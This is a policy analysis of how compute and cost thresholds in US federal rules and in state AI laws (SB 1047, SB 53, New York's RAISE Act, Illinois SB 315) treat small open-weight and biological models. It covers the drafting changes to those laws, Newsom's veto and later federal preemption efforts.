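The lower threshold for biological models also had a practical reason. These models were so much smaller than language models that a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed all of them. At least one existing model already exceeded 10^23. In July 2023 the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University had described xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10^23 operations.

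Two later models show how quickly the field passed the threshold. EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, built ESM3 to design proteins. The ESM3 paper, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, reports 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the largest version. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, trained Evo 2 on the genomes of a wide range of organisms. The larger Evo 2 model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, and the smaller has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The figures for xTrimoPGLM and Evo 2 in the table come from the formula for dense models.

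| Biological model | Year | Parameters | Training compute | Position against 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM | 2023 | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times over |
| ESM3, largest version | 2024 | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times over |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 2025 | 7 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 | almost exactly on it |
| Evo 2, larger version | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times over |

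Even the larger Evo 2 took 1/45 as much compute as the 10^26 threshold. ESM3 took about 1.5 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 8B, so whether a model of this scale was reportable under the order depended on the type of data it was trained on.

The smaller Evo 2 is the clearest case of a small open-weight model reaching a US compute threshold, but it may still have been too small for the reporting duty. The duty concerned dual-use foundation models, which needed tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and a wide range of uses. A specialised protein or DNA model arguably fails the last two conditions, whatever its size. However, the paragraph containing the thresholds covers "any model" above them. This broader reading is more plausible, because under the narrower one the biological threshold would have covered almost nothing. The question had no practical effect on Evo 2, because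 the Arc Institute released it in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

ESM3, released while the order was in force, shows a different gap, because the version that anyone could download was below the threshold. EvolutionaryScale kept the largest version closed and published the weights of one with 1.4 billion parameters. Even if it had trained the smaller version on as many tokens as the largest, about 1.8 trillion, the training would have used less than a sixth of 10^23 operations.

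Whether that is a failure depends on what the open version can do, which compute predicts poorly. The same threshold applies to a model trained on plant enzymes and one trained on human viruses. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences and listed toxins from the open model's training data, and the Arc Institute left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. These choices may matter more to safety than a tenfold difference in compute, but they don't affect the operation count. Others can also train an open-weight model on the missing sequences, using far less compute than the original developer did.

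The word "primarily" is also open to interpretation. A model trained on equal amounts of DNA and ordinary text might not have to be reported until its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations, even if it had learned as much biology as a specialised model above 10^23.

At Heim and Koessler's prices, reaching the lower threshold of 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, and 64 H100s at 50% utilisation would take about five weeks. A well-funded university laboratory could afford this, so the argument that a compute threshold exempts academics is much weaker for biology.

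### The separate inquiry into open weights

A separate section of the order, on open weights, asked the Commerce Department to study dual-use foundation models whose parameters are widely available. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting open weights, but also did not rule out a need for restrictions in the future.

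The NTIA considered marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other technology such as search engines. It weighed this risk against the benefits to research, competition and smaller companies. It recommended that the government collect evidence about open models, compare it with indicators of risk, and be ready to act if the evidence changed, possibly by restricting access.

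This is the argument that regulation may do more harm than good, applied to publication. It is reasonable given incomplete evidence, but waiting is riskier with open weights than with a closed service because publication is irreversible. Monitoring also needs information, and the order's reporting duty supplied none about general-purpose open models below 10^26 operations. The government would have had to test those models itself or rely on outside researchers. Like the reporting duty, the inquiry was limited by size, covering models with at least tens of billions of parameters.

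### The proposed reporting rule

The Commerce Department collected some information under the order through a mandatory survey, which its Bureau of Industry and Security sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. In September, the bureau proposed replacing this single survey with quarterly reports.

Under the proposed rule, anyone who planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations within six months would have to notify the bureau, then answer its detailed questions within 30 days. For the next seven quarters, they would have to report any changes or confirm that there were none. The rule covered individuals and universities as well as companies, but the bureau expected only well-resourced technology companies to cross the thresholds. The proposal also raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second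 and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre.

The proposed rule also changed what the model threshold measured. The order had applied it to the computing power used to train a model, while the rule applied it to the computing power used in a training run. The rule defined training to include later stages such as fine-tuning, but did not explicitly require developers to add the stages together. A company that split its training into several runs could have argued that each was below 10^26.

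The bureau estimated that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. That is about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, or roughly two months of one person's work. That much work is trivial for a company spending $70 million on compute, but not for a small laboratory spending $70,000.

The rule left out biological models. The bureau wrote that "a separate survey" would address those above 10^23 operations, but gave no date or details. The department had not finalized the rule by 20 January 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14148. That order rescinded Biden's, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records, and so ended both reporting thresholds.

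### The export rule on model weights

In its last week, the Biden administration used the 10^26 figure again in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 export rule that mainly concerned advanced chips. The rule also required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover open-weight models.

Under the rule, a developer could need a licence to send a closed model's parameters to one foreign customer, but not to publish them online for anyone to download. Export controls are designed to keep a technology from particular buyers, which is pointless once anyone can download it. The rule could have restricted publication itself, but the NTIA had advised against that kind of restriction six months earlier.

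The rule was based on export law, so it survived the revocation of Executive Order 14110. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### Federal thresholds at the end of 2026

The compute thresholds still in federal use apply to investors. Under a Treasury Department rule that took effect in January 2025, Americans must report certain investments in Chinese companies developing AI systems and may not make others. According to LexBlog, the reporting requirement applies above 10^23 operations and the prohibition above 10^25, or above 10^24 if the system was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Treasury Department says that the notifications are meant to show the government where money is going and that the prohibitions cover particularly acute threats.

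A lower threshold for biology therefore remains, though it is ten times the one in Biden's order and serves a different purpose. An American who invests in a private Chinese company training a model like Qwen3-8B may have to notify the Treasury, yet an American company training the same model has no federal duty to report it. Congress wrote the investment programme into law in December 2025. According to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), this had no immediate effect and investors must keep following the existing rule. HSF Kramer's *codifying the outbound investment security program* (2026) gives March 2027 as the deadline for new regulations.

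The federal government now relies on developers to submit their models for review voluntarily. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before releasing it to other trusted partners. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, and the Congressional Research Service explains that the decision depends on a classified test of cyber capabilities. The order does not define the term by compute or cost, so a small model could in principle qualify if it did well enough on the test. A biological model would not qualify for its biological abilities, however much compute it used.

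Open models may in practice be exempt from the Trump administration's pre-release review of AI models. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* cites reporting by Axios that the review will apply only to closed models, probably to help American companies compete with China. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes a narrower exemption for lower-cost open models, so it is unclear whether expensive open models are exempt. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

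Two bills in Congress would bring back mandatory thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers training models above 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require operators to be able to shut down their systems. It would apply only if training cost more than $100 million in computing, which is about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices. An operator offering the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Both bills' thresholds are far too high to cover small open models. In early December 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

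## How did SB 1047 treat small and open models, and why was it vetoed?

SB 1047, a 2024 California Senate bill, in practice exempted all small models, open or closed. Early drafts would also have covered smaller models that performed as well as very large ones, but Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed that clause in June 2024 after industry complaints. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered only large models.

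SB 1047 would have been much stricter than Executive Order 14110. Before training a "covered model", a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. The developer would also have had to test the model before release and hire an outside auditor every year. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage.

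### How the definition of a covered model changed

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to match those models on common benchmarks, or that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability. Training a model more efficiently would therefore not have exempted it.

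The April version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), worded this capability-equivalence clause differently. It covered a model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, developers would need less compute to reach that level, so the effective threshold would fall. A new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 8B would have come under the clause once training methods were about 139 times as efficient as in 2024.

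The April wording may have missed some efficient models because it based expected performance on the amount of compute. If a small model performed well because of unusually good data, its developer could have argued that its compute gave no reason to expect such results. The February wording left less room for this argument.

Both versions also let developers exempt large but harmless models. A developer could certify that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. For example, it could show that the model would do worse on every relevant benchmark than a model the bill did not cover and that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities.

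In an open letter of 20 May, Wiener (2024) wrote that he had met people from the open-source, startup and academic communities and was considering changes to the definition. He announced the main change at a public event soon afterwards. According to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, he said there that he did not want the bill to cover startups or people making smaller models.

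The California Legislature's amended text of 5 June 2024 deleted the equivalence clause and added a cost threshold of $100 million. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that critics had feared the clause would eventually cover smaller models with similar general capability. Their reading was reasonable, because the clause's main effect beyond the compute threshold was to cover such models.

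Later that month, the committee examining the bill removed the exemption for harmless large models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives two reasons. Developers had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, and the bill was based on the assumption that models above the compute threshold were inherently risky. The early drafts could cover a small model or exempt a large one based on its capability, but after this change only compute and cost determined which models the bill covered.

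| Version | New models covered | Fine-tuned version becomes the fine-tuner's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | No threshold |
| 16 April 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, or enough compute to expect the performance of a 10^26 model of 2024 | No threshold |
| 5 June 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Over 25% of the original compute |
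| Committee version, 18 June 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final version | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |

### How the cost threshold worked

The final text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), counted only the cost of compute, not salaries or data. The developer had to value that compute at average cloud prices at the start of training, regardless of what it paid.

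SB 1047 would have covered a model only if it crossed both the compute and cost thresholds, so the higher one determined which models were covered. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost threshold would have exempted some models above the compute threshold from the start. If compute keeps getting cheaper at the rate they cite, the same sum would buy about 5.7 × 10^26 operations after a little over four years. The bill would also have raised the $100 million each year with inflation, widening the exemption further.

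The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that a law that would have grown stronger over time would now grow weaker. Models outside it would become more capable as compute got cheaper and algorithms improved. But he expected little practical loss at first, since the largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model.

From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold. The Assembly committee wanted the agency to have this power partly because a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of causing critical harm. But at Heim and Koessler's prices, the compute for such a model costs about $7 million, which is below the cost threshold, so the bill would not have covered it even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25. The agency could have used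 its power to exempt more models, but hardly to include smaller ones. The committee acknowledged that the legislature might have to change the cost threshold if models trained with 10^26 operations became both cheap and dangerous.

### Three examples

Training Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took far less compute than the final bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, and that compute would cost less than 1% of the bill's $100 million threshold. Its developer would therefore have had no safety duties for it, however capable the model was and however many people downloaded it. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* notes that some whistleblower protections would still have applied to companies with no covered model.

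A startup that fine-tuned a covered open model would normally have been exempt too. For example, training an open dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 25 trillion tokens takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations and costs about $105 million at the same prices, so the model would be covered. A startup that fine-tuned all its parameters on 1 billion more tokens would spend about $4,200 on compute. To become a developer under the bill, the startup would have to train the model on about 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $21 million.

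The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning would have made no difference at those prices, because 3 × 10^25 operations already cost more than $20 million. It would have exempted more models only after prices had fallen for a little over two years, or if the agency had lowered the compute threshold for fine-tuning. With the $10 million threshold in the bill, startups could be sure that no agency could impose duties on fine-tuning that cost less than that.

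A new model whose compute cost $90 million at cloud prices would have been exempt, even though that sum buys about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Under the April version, that much compute would have been enough to cover it. Because the cost was calculated at cloud prices, a developer that paid $90 million to train a model in its own data centre would have been covered if the same compute cost $110 million in the cloud.

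### Why developers of open models objected

Developers of open models objected to SB 1047 mainly because they feared it would require them to shut down copies they no longer controlled and make them responsible for what other people did with their models. None of their existing models exceeded 10^26 operations, so these concerns were about the large open models they expected to release later.

The AI Alliance, an industry group backed by Meta and IBM, made the first objection in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It pointed out that developers lose control of an open model once someone downloads it, so they cannot switch off every copy. It also complained that the equivalence clause relied on undefined benchmarks and seemed intended to freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. The claim about a freeze is overstated, because the early drafts allowed developers to release more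 capable models if they met the safety requirements. But the clause would have applied those requirements to a growing share of open models.

The first draft defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and its derivatives on all computers within the control "of a person", without specifying which person. Wiener maintained that this meant only computers the developer controlled. The June text exempted models released under a standard licence rather than an individually negotiated one, and the final text limited the shutdown duty to training and to copies the developer controlled. This removed the objection but gave up the ability to stop a dangerous open model. Mowshowitz thought this exception undermined the purpose of the duty.

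Responsibility for modified models was harder to settle. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that small companies have access to advanced models because bigger companies release them. She expected the original developers to stop releasing models if they were liable for how others misused them. By this argument, the bill could hurt startups that had no duties under it. Because the bill was vetoed, her prediction was never tested.

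The amendments gave each fine-tuned model a responsible developer, but left the original developer responsible for most modifications. The June rule had transferred responsibility once fine-tuning used more than a quarter of the original compute, and the committee replaced it with the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee safety below that threshold. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's advice that its models' behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. That is about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's estimated training data.

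The sponsors responded mainly by limiting what the original developer had to prevent. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the sponsors, describes the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. They would be liable only if their model materially helped cause the harm. If an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible.

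The August amendments also seem to have introduced a drafting mistake. In the committee's version, any copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative of the original model. The final text counted such a copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which, read literally, excludes nearly all fine-tuned copies. This was probably unintended, because the bill still required the original developer to assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

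These answers dealt with most of the objections for developers of small open models, but not for a company planning to release the parameters of a covered model. Since users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the company would have had to show that the risk was reasonable even without them. This requirement could have prevented the open release of a sufficiently dangerous model, as it was meant to.

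### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove at least as dangerous as the models the bill covered. He gave no example of such a model and cited no test results.

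In his veto message, Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted regulation based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might need to act alone if Congress did not act.

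Newsom's objection that small models may be equally dangerous implies that the bill covered too few models, while his objection that it was too strict on basic uses of large models implies that it covered too many. He could consistently hold both views only if the law should select models by something other than size.

In a reply his office published the same day, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of large companies and pointed out that those companies acknowledge that the risks are real and growing. Mowshowitz attacked the idea of regulating uses instead of models, arguing that if developers are allowed to build unsafe systems, rules about how people use them will be unenforceable.

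Ari Kagan, who worked for another of the bill's sponsors, had made a similar case at the event where Wiener announced the cost threshold. Transformer quotes him as saying that the uses the bill was meant to prevent, such as a terrorist attack, are already illegal, and that the law does not stop terrorists. His argument is a strong answer to the objection about deployment, at least for deliberate attacks. But it also applies to small models, so it does not explain why the bill should protect the public only from large ones.

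### What Newsom's argument supports

Newsom's claim about small models is a poor reason to have no law. The veto left large models without the bill's safeguards and did nothing about small ones. It was safer than signing the bill only if the false sense of security he warned of would have done more harm than the safeguards prevented. Newsom offered no evidence of this, and laws often start with the largest companies or products without implying that everything else is safe. His other concerns, about innovation and needless duties on basic uses, are better reasons to reject the bill.

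A lower size threshold would address the claim directly. To cover Llama 3.1 8B, the legislature would have had to cut the compute threshold by a factor of 139 and the cost threshold to well under $1 million. But the same audits and safety plans would then have applied to universities and small companies, most of whose models are harmless. Newsom was also worried about curtailing innovation, so he cannot have wanted such a law.

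Newsom's argument best supports replacing or supplementing the bill's trigger with one based on what a model can do. The bill once had such a trigger, the equivalence clause, but Wiener removed it to reassure developers of smaller models. Newsom then objected that the bill ignored the danger from smaller models. Restoring the clause would have met only part of his objection, because it compared models on general performance. A model trained only to design proteins would do badly on general benchmarks even if it could help someone design a toxin.

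Executive Order 14110, still in force at the time, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for specialised biological models, but SB 1047 had no equivalent. The legislature could have added one, or required a safety plan for any model that scored above a set level on tests of dangerous skills. However, someone would have to test small models to find out which ones are dangerous, and requiring every developer to do so would bring back much of the burden that the size thresholds avoid.

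Newsom also suggested a trigger based on deployment, which would suit different risks. It could cover an 8-billion-parameter model that helps a hospital decide whom to treat, and exempt a large model that summarises emails. It would do little about a criminal who downloads an open model and runs it privately, because the developer may never learn of that use and the criminal will not report it. Since SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure, this trigger could have supplemented the bill's approach but not replaced it.

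Newsom could not amend the bill, so a veto was his only way to seek a different trigger. He set up a working group to produce the trajectory analysis he had asked for. Its leaders included computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 without requiring a shutdown capability.

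## Which models do SB 53 and the later state laws exempt?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 exempt every model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, regardless of what the model can do or who developed it. The exemption covers all small general-purpose models, open or closed, and some very large ones, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Revenue matters only for developers that have trained a model above the threshold, and it determines how many duties they have. New York's legislature also passed a clause on distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, but removed it before the law's current start date.

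### Compute and revenue in SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law mainly requires developers to publish information about safety and report incidents. It covers developers that meet a compute test, and those that also meet a revenue test have heavier duties.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. SB 1047 also had a cost threshold, but SB 53 does not, so cheaper hardware will not take models out of its scope.

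SB 53 would probably exempt specialised biological models such as ESM3 and Evo 2 even if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, because they are not designed for general output. It also lacks the lower threshold for biology that Executive Order 14110 set.

The compute count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification the developer performs later. The federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 did not clearly require developers to add these stages together. Adding them makes little difference for small models, because they are far below the threshold.

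A startup that fine-tunes another company's open frontier model is probably exempt too. The modified model is still a frontier model, because the original training run counts. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model, and the startup has used only a tiny fraction of that. The original developer has to report only on versions it releases itself, so nobody has to publish anything about the startup's version.

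A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. A minority investor without control does not count as an affiliate. A frontier developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 would take on the heavier duties in January 2028.

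| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes, on basics such as intended uses and restrictions | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
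| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, nor about compliance with its own safety framework |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
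| Pay civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law, but the Attorney General can't seek SB 53's civil penalty against it. The developer's safety staff can still sue if it retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

SB 53 treats open and closed frontier models alike. Publishing a model's parameters counts as deploying it, so developers must publish the same transparency report for either kind.

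### What the developer of a small open model owes

A company that has never trained a frontier model has no obligations under SB 53 if it releases a new open model with 8 billion parameters and the same training compute as Llama 3.1 8B. This is true whether the company is a startup or has $100 billion in revenue.

A large company that has also trained a frontier model is a large frontier developer, but it still has almost no duties for the small model. Its safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports need to cover only its frontier models. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving other foundation models.

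The exception concerns whistleblowers. The main part of SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control. Because the definition covers only frontier models, an 8-billion-parameter model cannot pose a catastrophic risk under it, even if the model helps someone build a weapon that kills thousands.

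The whistleblower provisions use a wider definition that refers to foundation models of any size. A member of a frontier developer's safety staff could therefore warn the Attorney General that one of the company's small models poses such a danger, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. SB 53 gives no such protection to staff at a startup that has trained only small models.

Under the law, a frontier developer can disregard the risk from information its model provides if the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. The developer therefore can't disregard its model's help with a weapon just because a small open model already gives the same help.

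In its findings for SB 53, the legislature wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It did not justify the exemption by claiming that small models are safe. It acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, and the same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed. But SB 53 is less likely to create the false sense of security he warned of, because the legislature acknowledged the gap in its findings.

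### The expert report behind SB 53

The working group Newsom set up after the veto published its final report in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, set out principles for the state's next attempt at a law. As Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report for AI Governance* explains, they compared four kinds of threshold:

- properties of the developer, such as its size
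- the cost of the model, including its training compute
- properties of the model, such as benchmark results
- the model's impact, such as its number of users

The California Frontier AI Working Group cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's traits, such as its number of employees, because these could miss important companies. It thought training compute might be the "most attractive option" for policymakers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

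The draft also recommended updating thresholds over time. The Institute for Law & AI agreed in its 2025 comments, titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, and warned that compute thresholds could become obsolete as algorithms improve and developers distil large models into smaller ones.

SB 53 was meant to implement the report's recommendations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). It follows the report by using compute to select developers and requiring a regular review. However, it also uses a revenue threshold, and the report cautioned against thresholds based on properties of the developer.

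The conflict is limited because a company with little revenue still has to publish transparency reports and report incidents once it trains a frontier model. But it doesn't need a safety framework and can't be fined, even though its model may be as dangerous as a larger company's. The report's warning about missing important companies therefore still applies to the heavier duties.

### Who can change California's definitions

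Only the legislature can change SB 53's thresholds, by passing another law. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold without a new law.

The department must consider comparable federal and international thresholds and consult academics, companies and the open-source community. It should prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training a model and outsiders can verify. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, whereas developers can't apply a threshold based on dangerous capabilities before training.

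The review is also unlikely to bring small models into the law. Its stated aim is to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier, which is a reason to raise the threshold as the leading developers use more compute. Under that aim, the department has no reason to recommend a lower threshold because of a dangerous small model well behind the frontier. To cover such models, the legislature would have to make its own finding and act outside the review.

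### New York's RAISE Act and its distillation clause

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Under that version, a model counted as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or if its developer produced it by distilling such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. An early text of the bill defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller model with similar capabilities.

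This clause addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, since a distilled model can gain abilities from a larger model without using as much compute as the larger model's training did. But it would have covered few small models. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the $5 million threshold buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a dense model with 79 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The compute for Llama 3.1 8B costs about a tenth of that amount. A distilled model with 33 billion parameters would have had to train on about 36 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

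The clause also did not cover most outside companies that distilled someone else's model. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the law applied only to large developers, meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have trained a frontier model under the clause but had no duties under the law. In practice, the clause would mainly have covered the cheaper models that the biggest developers distilled from their own.

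New York repealed the clause in 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with its sponsors, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original provisions with definitions that are almost identical to California's and do not mention distillation. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, so it may have been in force for about a week before the amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

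Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment as narrowing the group of developers with the heaviest duties, because it replaced the test based on compute spending with California's $500 million revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But it extended the basic duties to some developers that the original text exempted, such as a company that spends $90 million on compute to train its only frontier model.

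Most of the remaining differences from SB 53 concern companies that have crossed the thresholds. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Large frontier developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. The act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research, though few could afford to cross the compute threshold.

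For small models, the New York law is slightly narrower than California's. It has no whistleblower protections and does not encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. From 2028 the new office must publish a yearly report with any recommended changes to the law. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, but not for small models, because the act applies only to frontier models.

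### Illinois and the first audit requirement

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large frontier developers must start registering with the state's emergency management agency. They have until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework.

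SB 315 is the only one of the three laws that requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

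The audit checks whether the developer complied with the rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. It does not independently establish whether a model is safe or cover the developer's small models. The whistleblower protections are narrower than California's because Illinois defines catastrophic risk throughout the law in terms of frontier models. A safety employee who warned about a small model would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

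Illinois also defines a frontier developer less clearly than California and New York. Its definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", but does not explicitly require that person to have supplied all of it. A regulator could argue that someone who fine-tunes an open frontier model is covered because the original training run counts. The more natural reading is that the developer must have used more than 10^26 operations itself, since otherwise a hobbyist with a few hundred dollars of compute would have to publish transparency reports.

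The emergency management agency must recommend any changes to the law in a yearly report, first due by 1 January 2029. As in the other two states, only the legislature can change the thresholds.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Federal action had not displaced any of the three laws by early December 2026. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules, which override them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute. Neither had led to a court ruling that settled the question.

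Federal pressure has had more effect on bills than on enacted laws. Utah's HB 286 would have used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. The White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

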